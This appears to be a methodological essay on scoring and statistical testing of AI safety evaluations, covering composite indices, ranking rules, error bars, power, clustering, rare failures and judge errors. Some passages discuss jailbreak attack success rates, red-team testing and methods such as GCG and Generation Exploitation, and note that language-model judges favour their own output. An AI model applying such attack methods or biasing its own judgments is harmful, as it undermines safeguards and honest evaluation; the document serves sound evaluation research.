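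Jailbreak success correlates at 0.996 with uplift, which is the jailbreak success rate minus the success rate for plain requests. Plain requests succeeded at most 16.8% of the time, so subtracting their rate barely changes the order of the models. Pal warns that the composite counts ASR, the attack success rate, "twice" and offers it as a description of each model's profile, not as a calibrated metric.

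A sub-score based on a difference can also be good when both underlying numbers are bad. The gap between jailbreak success rates for cybercrime and weapons requests is smaller for Phi-3.5-mini than for DeepSeek-V3 (3.1 points against 8.5), so Phi-3.5-mini gets the better sub-score. But jailbreaks succeeded far more often against Phi-3.5-mini in both categories (30.4% against 14.8% for cybercrime, and 27.3% against 6.3% for weapons). Similarly, a model that complied with every request, with or without a jailbreak, would get full marks for uplift because jailbreaks would not make it any more compliant.

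### Two ways to build a capability index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis chose. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for 25% of the score, and each test for 5% to 15%. Grouping the tests limits the effect of near-duplicates, because another coding test would have to share the 25% for coding.

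One evaluation, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a number computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so adding a new model can't change older models' totals the way adding model C did under min-max scaling. The width of the range also affects how much the evaluation counts toward the index. With a weight of 15% and a range of 2,000, a model needs about 133 more Elo points to gain one index point. With a range of 1,000, it would need about 67.

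The index also has a veto for serious mistakes. In AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office software, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition it must leave intact. But the evaluation has 657 tasks and a weight of 5%, so one violation lowers the index by at most 0.008 points, which the model can easily make up elsewhere.

Like any average, the total doesn't show how a model scored in each area. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, from scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

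The research institute Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) differently. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as combining 41 benchmarks, even though few models have scores on all of them. Its *Methodology* applies the two-parameter curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

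Epoch estimates all three together from the benchmark scores. When several models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much the two differ in difficulty, so Epoch can compare models that took only one of them. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same two scores therefore imply a larger capability gap between models on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and a plain average of the percentages doesn't adjust for this.

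The weights in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from a statistical fit rather than being set by hand. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the fit gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal. These weights are valid only to the extent that one general capability drives the scores on all 41 benchmarks, and Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its field. A model's ECI can also shift slightly when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, because Epoch fits them all jointly.

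The choice of benchmarks still matters. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimates capability from one field at a time. In its illustration, a model has an ECI of 160 on mathematics and 155 overall.

Epoch's method would be hard to apply to safety. It allows only positive slopes, so models higher on the scale must do better on every benchmark. Stricter models tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so no single scale of this kind could fit both that test and the tests of harmful requests well.

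### Combining rankings

An evaluator can avoid arguments about units by keeping only the order of the models on each test. Stanford's general-purpose HELM benchmark did this by ranking models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen test. Economists have long studied such rules as voting systems; here the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates.

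In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a consistent ranking.
- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, the result does too.
- No single voter decides the result regardless of the others.
- The order of two candidates in the result depends only on how the voters rank those two.

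Win rates violate the last condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, here called X, Y and Z, then add a fourth model, W.

| Number of tests | Order before | Order after adding W |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W is added, X and Y each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and share first place. Afterwards Y has 19 wins and X has 16 (the paper mistakenly gives 17, but the order is the same either way). Y moves ahead even though X and Y keep the same order on every test. Deciding each pair by majority vote doesn't help here, because X beats Y on six tests, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so the ranking is circular.

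Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input. It doesn't apply to an average of raw percentages, which also uses the size of the gaps between models. Model A's average doesn't depend on how model C did, and the average meets the theorem's other conditions too, provided at least two tests carry enough weight to affect the order. But averaging assumes that points on different tests are comparable. Evaluators try to make them comparable with min-max or standard scores, but when they compute those scores from the pool of models, a third model's results can again affect how two others compare.

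The rule for combining scores also affects how much a developer gains by training on a benchmark's own data, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats as manipulating the vote. Once a model ranks first on a test, more training on that test can't raise its win rate, but every further point still raises its arithmetic mean.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt studied how unstable real benchmarks are, including those that average scores. They measured diversity by how much model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to about 1 for random ones. They measured sensitivity by searching for the irrelevant change that would disturb the overall ranking most.

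For benchmarks that average scores, the change replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, so it affects the average in the same way as giving the task less weight. For benchmarks that use win rates, the change added weaker models to the top 20%.

Zhang and Hardt conclude that there is a trade-off between a benchmark's diversity and its stability. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96, or 0.77 when sensitivity was measured as the largest change in any one model's rank. Across eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. OpenLLM, a leaderboard of six varied tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and some model could move 86% of the way through the ranking. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, had a diversity of 0.13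 and a largest move of 33%.

If one model scores better than another on every test, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. The weights can change the order only when each model does better on some of the tests, as with A and B. The eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied often rank models differently, so a ranking based on their average would probably be sensitive to the weights.

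But these are worst cases, found by a search that allowed some tasks to lose about 99% of their correct answers. When every task kept at least half, which is closer to an ordinary disagreement about weights, some model among OpenLLM's top 100 could still move about 45 places. It is also debatable whether a change equivalent to reweighting is irrelevant, since for someone who thinks prompt injection matters twice as much as truthfulness, the ranking ought to change with the weights. Developers can compute both measures for their own suites with *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package from Hardt's group.

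In a later reply, *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about rankings. They argue that benchmarks don't need a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, because real results have structure. They studied HELM's results on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, and treated metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters.

The problems that Arrow's theorem predicts did appear. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two others when the metrics were combined by average rank. In one case, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of the sixteen models, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Yet pairwise majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the 198,702 cases examined, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent when the metrics were three measures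 of accuracy, but only 80.84% of the time when they were one measure of accuracy, speed and length.

Majority voting among an odd number of metrics always gives a consistent ranking if the metrics are single-peaked. This means the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric has one best spot and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Some safety tests might fit this pattern with models arranged from lenient to strict. The best spot would be at the strict end for tests of harmful requests and at the lenient end for tests of harmless ones. A truthfulness test could easily break the pattern, since truthfulness is nearly independent of strictness.

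Majority voting ignores how large each difference is. B beats A on three tests to one, and would still do so if it had lost sixty points on harmless requests instead of six. When the votes form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. They tried their procedure on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Majority voting gave a full ranking on 40 of them and a single overall winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

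## How large a difference must be to stand out from sampling noise

Each component score is an estimate, but a plain average, a geometric mean and a majority vote all treat it as exact. Model A's 81 for resisting prompt injection comes from 100 items, and another 100 items of the same kind could easily have produced a 77 or an 85. With equal weights, a four-point change in that component moves the composite by one point, which is as large as model B's lead.

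*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. A score then estimates how the model would do on the whole population, and its standard error is the typical gap between that estimate and the true value. Most of the noise discussed in this section depends on that assumption. If a developer claimed only that B passed more of these particular 1,300 items, the only uncertainty would come from randomness in the replies. Claims about safety nearly always extend beyond the tested items.

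### The standard error of a composite

For a component with pass-or-fail marks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_k = \sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

where *p_k* is the share of items passed and *n_k* the number of items. For A's prompt injection score this gives 3.9 points, and for its truthfulness score, which rests on 400 items, 2.3 points. An evaluator needs four times as many items to halve the error.

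Miller gives formulas for one test at a time, but the ordinary rule for the variance of a weighted sum extends them to a composite:

$$\text{SE}_S^2 = \sum_k w_k^2\,\text{SE}_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\,\text{Cov}(x_k, x_l)$$

The second sum runs over pairs of components. Its covariance terms measure how much the sampling errors of two components vary together, and they are zero if each component has its own independently chosen items. They can be zero even when two components' scores are strongly correlated across models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models almost identically, but an easy draw of HarmBench items doesn't make the draw of SORRY-Bench items any easier.

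Errors are correlated in a judged audit because the judge marks each conversation for many behaviours at once, so a batch of unusually gentle conversations improves all those marks together. If the errors in A's four components had pairwise correlations of 0.3, its composite would have a standard error of 1.66 instead of 1.27. An evaluator can avoid estimating the covariances by computing the composite separately for each conversation and then taking the standard error of the mean of those values.

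For the difference between two models,

$$\text{SE}_{B-A}^2 = \text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(S_A, S_B)$$

The last term is zero if the two models answered separately drawn items. The table makes that assumption for now.

| Component | Items | SE for A | SE for B | B minus A | Share of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 400 | 1.36 | 0.85 | +5 | 5% |
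| Answering harmless requests | 400 | 1.79 | 2.04 | −6 | 15% |
| Truthfulness | 400 | 2.29 | 2.27 | +1 | 21% |
| Resisting prompt injection | 100 | 3.92 | 3.57 | +4 | 58% |
| Composite | 1,300 | 1.27 | 1.19 | +1.0 | 100% |

The difference between the composites has a standard error of 1.74 points, so B's one-point lead is little more than half a standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to +4.4. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least one point in either direction would occur about 57% of the time.

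### What the test could have detected

Since the result is inconclusive, the developer will want to know whether the test ever had a chance. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 3.4 points. A true difference of exactly 3.4 points would pass that threshold only half the time, because the measured value is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

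$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}_{B-A} \approx 2.8 \times 1.74 \approx 4.9$$

This is the minimum detectable difference at 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. A smaller improvement might still reach significance, but the developer can't count on it.

If B really is one point better, the test has only about a 9% chance of a significant result. Even a significant result from a test this small is weaker evidence than it seems. Any significant gap would be at least 3.4 points, more than three times the true difference, and about one in sixteen would put A ahead.

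A non-significant result is equally easy to misread. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, a 2026 paper on AI code editing, reports that a change of wording raised one model's result by 27.6 points, while the minimum detectable difference was 34.9. Such a comparison can neither show nor rule out an effect of that size. If a developer reports "no significant change" in a new model's safety without giving the minimum detectable difference, readers can't tell whether safety stayed about the same or the test was too weak to detect a change.

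Detecting a difference of one point instead of 4.9 would take about 24 times as many items, or roughly 31,000 per model. Before adding that many, the developer should check which components produce the most noise. The prompt injection component has 8% of the items but accounts for 58% of the noise variance. Adding 300 items there would lower the detectable difference to 3.7 points, while spreading them over the other three components would lower it only to 4.7. Keeping the total at 1,300 items but dividing them equally among the four components would lower it to 4.1.

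### Very small tests

These calculations assume that sampling error follows a bell curve, which works well for averages over many items. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts this method for benchmarks with thousands of items but argues against it for those with fewer than a few hundred, because it usually understates the uncertainty dramatically there.

The formula is least accurate for scores near 0 or 100. If a model passes every item on a 20-item test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model that fails 10% of the time would pass all 20 about one time in eight. The formula is more accurate for scores further from the ends. For A's 81 out of 100, the bell-curve interval is 73 to 89, and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, is 72 to 87.

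### Giving both models the same items

Developers usually run both models on the same items, and the analysis should account for this. Some items are hard for nearly every model, so a sample with many of them lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. The covariance term subtracts this shared error from the variance of the difference.

If the marks of A and B have a correlation of 0.5 across the items of each component, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.74 to 1.24 and the minimum detectable difference from 4.9 to 3.5. This improvement requires no new replies from the models and no extra spending. Detecting a difference of one point would still take about twelve times as many items.

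Pairing works because only the items on which two models disagree can show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between video systems. A failed 32 of the 400 harmful requests and B failed 12. If both failed the same 10, they disagree on 24 of the 400 requests, with 22 that only B passed and 2 that only A passed. Equally strict models should split those 24 about evenly, and a split of 22 to 2 or more uneven would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 tries.

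A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for capability tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that across 40 comparisons among five small open models, an unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired data.) In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), pairing on 80 shared items reduced the smallest detectable gap by 41%. Pairing could help more or less on safety tests, depending on how much models overlap in the requests they fail.

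Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in planning a paired test. Some common power calculators return the number of items for each of two separate groups. A user who multiplies that number by one minus the correlation, as a textbook adjustment suggests, gets half the number needed. For example, a test needs 1,028 items to distinguish accuracies of 65% and 60% at a correlation of 0.3, but this shortcut gives 515.

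### Asking each question several times

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from the randomness of the model's replies. Collecting *K* replies to every item and averaging the marks divides only the second part by *K*. The number of items needed for a paired comparison is then

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

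Here *z_α/2* and *z_β* are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before, and *δ* is the difference to detect. Each *σ²* term is the variance of one model's marks over repeated attempts at the same item, averaged across items. *ω²* is the variance across items of the gap between the two models' chances of passing.

Miller's worked example contains a mistake. With two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, Miller says that pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12. The advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is based on the 1/9 figure, which means 969 questions are needed to detect a three-point difference, whereas the correct variance reduces that to 727.

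That example also assumes replies with no randomness. If each model instead gives one pass-or-fail reply per question, and its chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in another of Miller's examples, each *σ²* is 1/6. The same calculation then gives about 3,600 questions, so 1,000 could be far too few for a developer using single replies.

For models A and B, suppose that randomness in the replies supplies a third of the variance of the marks. Five replies per item would lower the paired standard error from 1.24 to 0.85 and the minimum detectable difference from 3.5 to 2.4. Even with unlimited replies per item, the minimum detectable difference would not fall below about 2.0, because the choice of items still matters. Using the same total number of replies on five times as many items, one for each item, would lower it to 1.5. New items are therefore the better choice when the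 developer can get them, but good ones are expensive to write and another reply costs very little.

Repeating each item helps much more on some tests than on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two replies to the same TruthfulQA item get different marks a quarter of the time. At that rate, randomness in the replies contributes a variance of 0.125. This is 60% of the total variance for a component with a 70% pass rate, so repetition would help a good deal. It would hardly help on a test like Do-Not-Answer, where marks rarely change between runs.

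A single run can fail to show which of two systems is better. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every test of reasoning systems 30 times. On a question-answering benchmark, the best of the ten prompting strategies beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model did so in 88%. Someone who ran the top two strategies once each would have had nearly a one in four chance of not seeing the better one ahead.

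Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model varies its choice of words. A model that passes an item 60% of the time at the normal setting may pass it every time at temperature zero, and one that passes 40% of the time may always fail. In Miller's example, this rounding triples the part of the variance that repetition can't remove. Lowering the temperature also means testing a model that behaves differently from the one people use. It doesn't reliably remove the randomness either, since Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much variation between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment among the other sources of randomness.

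For multiple-choice items, an evaluator can often avoid the problem by using the probability the model assigns to the right answer as the score, instead of sampling an answer and marking it.

### Items that resemble one another

Test writers often produce many items from one template. A set of 100 prompt injections might consist of ten hidden instructions, each placed in ten different emails. A model that ignores an instruction in one email will probably ignore it in the others, so the 100 items contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

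The clustered standard error allows for this. With *s_i* as the mark on item *i* and *s̄* as the average mark,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster *c* before squaring. If the items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling. For a paired comparison, the evaluator replaces *s_i* with the difference between the two models' marks.

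Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each translated into ten languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one.

For planning, statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between marks within a cluster. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ten items per cluster with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. In the prompt injection component, that design effect makes 100 items equivalent to about 53 independent ones and raises the unpaired detectable difference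 for the composite from 4.9 to 6.0 points.

Repeated replies to one item also form a cluster. The code-editing study ran each task 13 times and had design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, 13 repetitions gave hardly more information than one, so counting them as 13 independent results would make the error bars far too narrow.

Published figures sometimes leave it unclear whether the unit is the prompt or the response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate what share of prompts can produce a harmful response (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not how often a user would receive one.

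Whether to cluster questions by topic depends on the claim being made. Kotawala compared the fourth- and fifth-ranked models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 questions would be enough to detect that gap if all questions were independent. Clustering by subject raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the exam contains, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. Clustering is appropriate for judging which model would do better on other subjects, but it overstates the uncertainty if only these 14 matter, because they are then not a sample from a larger set. A safety developer faces the same choice with categories of harm.

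### Fixing the detectable difference in advance

A developer who works out the smallest difference a test can detect before running it can't later adjust that figure to suit the result. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, propose doing this in studies of quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Such studies often conclude that the smaller model performs as well as the original, even though the test may have been too small to detect a loss.

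Their planning formula needs only the number of shared items *m* and the share *d* of items on which the two versions' marks differ:

$$\delta \le (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{d/m}$$

With 500 items, the detectable difference is 4.0 points if the versions disagree on 10% of items and 2.8 points if they disagree on 5%. Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with their compressed versions on four benchmarks, and the largest change was 3.2 points. That change is detectable at 5% disagreement but not at 10%. They couldn't tell which rate applied because they hadn't kept the marks for individual items. Those marks are worth saving because they take up almost no space and are necessary for any paired analysis.

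For a composite, the formula uses the sum of *w_k² d_k/n_k* over the components in place of *d/m*. For the invented test, assuming 10% disagreement in every component gives a detectable difference of 2.9 points, and assuming 20% gives 4.1. The developer could publish the more cautious figure beforehand and check the disagreement rate afterwards. Whether detecting a four-point difference is good enough depends on how large a change would matter.

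### Rare failures

A percentage score may be worst at detecting the failures that worry people most. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of the prompts in some category and its successor does so for 0.5%, the rate of harm has halved, but the component score moves by only half a point.

Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect this improvement. Power ranged from 14.9% for the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, had 18.7%. The calculation assumes the same harm rate for every suite and distinguishes them only by their number of items. It does this even for XSTest's harmless prompts, which don't measure harmful replies. The figures therefore show the power of tests of these sizes and don't measure the suites' quality.

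For 80% power, Kaur gives about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The standard formula for two separate samples confirms it:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.995)}{(0.01 - 0.005)^2} \approx 3{,}679$$

A two-sided test, which would also detect a deterioration, replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and needs about 4,670 prompts. Pairing could again reduce the number needed. In the best case, where the successor fails only on prompts that the older model also failed, about 1,350 shared prompts would be enough for the one-sided test, which is still more than three times the size of HarmBench.

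Showing that one model's harm rate is low takes fewer prompts than showing that it is lower than another model's. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent prompts, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 299 prompts is less than 5%, so seeing none is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Similarly, no failures in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

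Clean runs are much weaker evidence about rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing 520 without a failure, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to make a clean run unlikely. For a model that fails once in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000.

In 400 requests each, A gave nerve agent instructions once and B gave them three times. These counts can't rank the models, because if both were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur 62.5% of the time. The counts do give information about each model's own failure rate. The upper limit on B's rate for such requests is just under 2%, with 95% confidence, and the claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 can be rejected for both models.

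For very rare failures, Kaur recommends more discriminating tests rather than longer lists of prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team can't break the model, that single result is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be, when unsafe and safe models fail on 0.1% and 0.05% of prompts respectively. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and the first can be measured only on a reference model already known to be unsafe. Even if the team makes a hundred attempts, they count as one trial because each builds on the last.

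These limits apply only to requests like those in the test. A run on AdvBench with no failures puts no limit on how often the model fails when users phrase requests differently, unless someone can show that the test resembles what users send.

### Improvements where the test has no items

More replies can't reveal a change at a level of difficulty that the test doesn't cover. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place a benchmark's items on a scale of difficulty and look for gaps. Suppose a refusal test contains only blunt requests, which every model refuses, and elaborate jailbreaks, which defeat every model. A developer could make a model much better at refusing lightly disguised requests without changing its score.

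Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for an improvement of at least a given size across some interval of difficulty. If the interval is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, then in the worst case no statistical test detects the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm, however many replies the evaluator collects. A test with a 5% significance level would then report an improvement 5% of the time whether or not there was one. If the interval is wider than the gap, at least one item lies inside it, and enough repetition will reveal the improvement.

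In the worst case, an improvement stops exactly at the edges of the gap. But training that helps with lightly disguised requests would probably also help a little with the blunter and cleverer ones on either side, and the test could detect that. The theorem is better read as a warning about coverage than as a prediction that real progress will go unseen.

Among 25 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, medicine and other skills, eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the difficulty range. Small tests were affected most, but HumanEval, with 164 coding problems, had a gap of 16.5%. None of the 25 was a safety benchmark. The saturated tests in HELM Safety have a related problem because they have little room to show improvement.

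Gaps are fairly easy to fill. Sun and colleagues used a language model to rewrite existing items to a chosen difficulty, and people checked the results. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the total size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Three items can hardly reduce the standard error, so filling gaps fixes a different weakness from the one that adding thousands of items would fix.

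### Many comparisons at once

A developer who compares two models on 40 components at the 5% level should expect about two significant differences even if the models are identical. If the comparisons are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. The largest of the 40 differences can therefore easily be noise, even if it is significant at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a result is significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.00125 instead of 0.05. (The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal.) The correction reduces power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. The detectable difference on each component grows by about 45% unless the developer uses about 2.1 times as many items. *Plausible but Not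 Valid* (2026) compares 37 models in all 666 possible pairs on 100 items. Correcting for the number of pairs raised the detectable difference there from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

Holm's method is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction and gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. If A and B are tested on separate items, the *p*-values for their differences are 0.002 for harmful requests, 0.027 for harmless ones, 0.45 for prompt injection and 0.76 for truthfulness. The first is below its threshold of 0.0125, but the second is above its threshold of 0.017, so the developer could claim that B refuses more harmful requests but not that it refuses more harmless ones. If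 A and B are tested on the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the *p*-value for harmless requests drops to 0.002 and both claims hold, although the one-point difference in the composite is still far from significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also changes which gaps on real leaderboards count as significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares many language models on shared items by fitting one statistical model to all the marks together. With two language models, this method gives the same paired and clustered standard errors as Miller's formulas.

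The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm, which is sensible for a developer announcing improvements. But their stricter thresholds make it easier to miss a component that has become worse, so they are less suitable for a developer looking for new dangers. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, and the developer can then retest those components on fresh items.

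A composite that the developer chose beforehand needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it is a single comparison. This is an advantage over a table of 40 components, but it disappears if the developer tries several weightings and publishes the most flattering one. Testing a model repeatedly during training and stopping at the first significant gain has the same effect. Some methods remain valid under repeated testing, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they required 2.15 times as many items as a single test at the end.

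## Differences caused by the judge, the auditor or a new version of the test

A larger test reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes repeatedly. In the invented comparison, the judge scored A as refusing 368 of the 400 harmful requests and B as refusing 388. That gap is far too large to blame on chance, but it could come entirely from the judge's errors. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies from either model but also calls 7% of A's safe replies harmful, against 2% of B's, perhaps because A tends to restate a request before refusing it. The scores then imply that both models give harmful replies to about 1% of the requests. With the models level on this component, A leads on the composite by about a quarter of a point. Using 40,000 requests would narrow the error bar but leave the result just as wrong.

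### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

A model's measured score can be written as

$$Y_m = T_m + c + d_m + e_m$$

Here *T_m* is the score that model *m* would get from a perfect instrument, and *c* is an offset that affects every model equally, such as a strict judge who takes three points off everyone. The term *d_m* is an error that affects only model *m* under this judge and auditor, and *e_m* is random variation that changes from one rerun to the next. For two models,

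$$Y_B - Y_A = (T_B - T_A) + (d_B - d_A) + (e_B - e_A)$$

The offset *c* cancels out as long as both models had the same judge and auditor. Averaging over more reruns reduces the random part but doesn't change *d_B* − *d_A*, which looks the same in the scores as a real difference in safety.

The offset also matters when a developer compares a model with a fixed threshold instead of another model. If the rule is to release only models that score above 80, a judge that scores three points lower can block a model that would otherwise pass.

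With pass-or-fail verdicts, even errors that are the same for both models don't cancel completely. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues give the expected attack success rate (ASR) that a judge will report:

$$E(\text{ASR}) = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

A judge recognizes a share *t* of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share *f* of failed attacks as successes. If *t* and *f* are the same for two models, the measured gap between their attack success rates is (*t* − *f*) times the true gap. With *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.3, a true gap of ten points appears as six. The models stay in the right order, but the difference is harder to detect.

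If *t* or *f* differs between the models, the models' order can change too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed equally often against two systems and the judge is equally accurate on both. The judge's two error rates in the table can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | True success rate | Successes recognized | False alarms | Judge's accuracy | Measured success rate |
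|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Second system | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The second system looks 14 points less safe because the judge labels its replies harmful more readily. A developer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output when acting as judges.

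An evaluator can correct for these errors by having people grade a sample of each model's replies, estimating *t* and *f* for each model, and solving the equation:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

For both systems in the table this gives 50%. The sample has to include replies from every model under comparison, and its sampling error adds to the uncertainty of the result. When harmful replies are rare, the false alarm rate needs to be estimated most carefully. In the example of A and B, a five-point difference in that rate created almost the whole gap.

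### Success rates that count different things

A perfect judge wouldn't make every pair of success rates comparable. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

One published comparison did not meet the first condition. It reported that a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, while an older method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, and only the most harmful-looking reply was counted, while GCG had a single try. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

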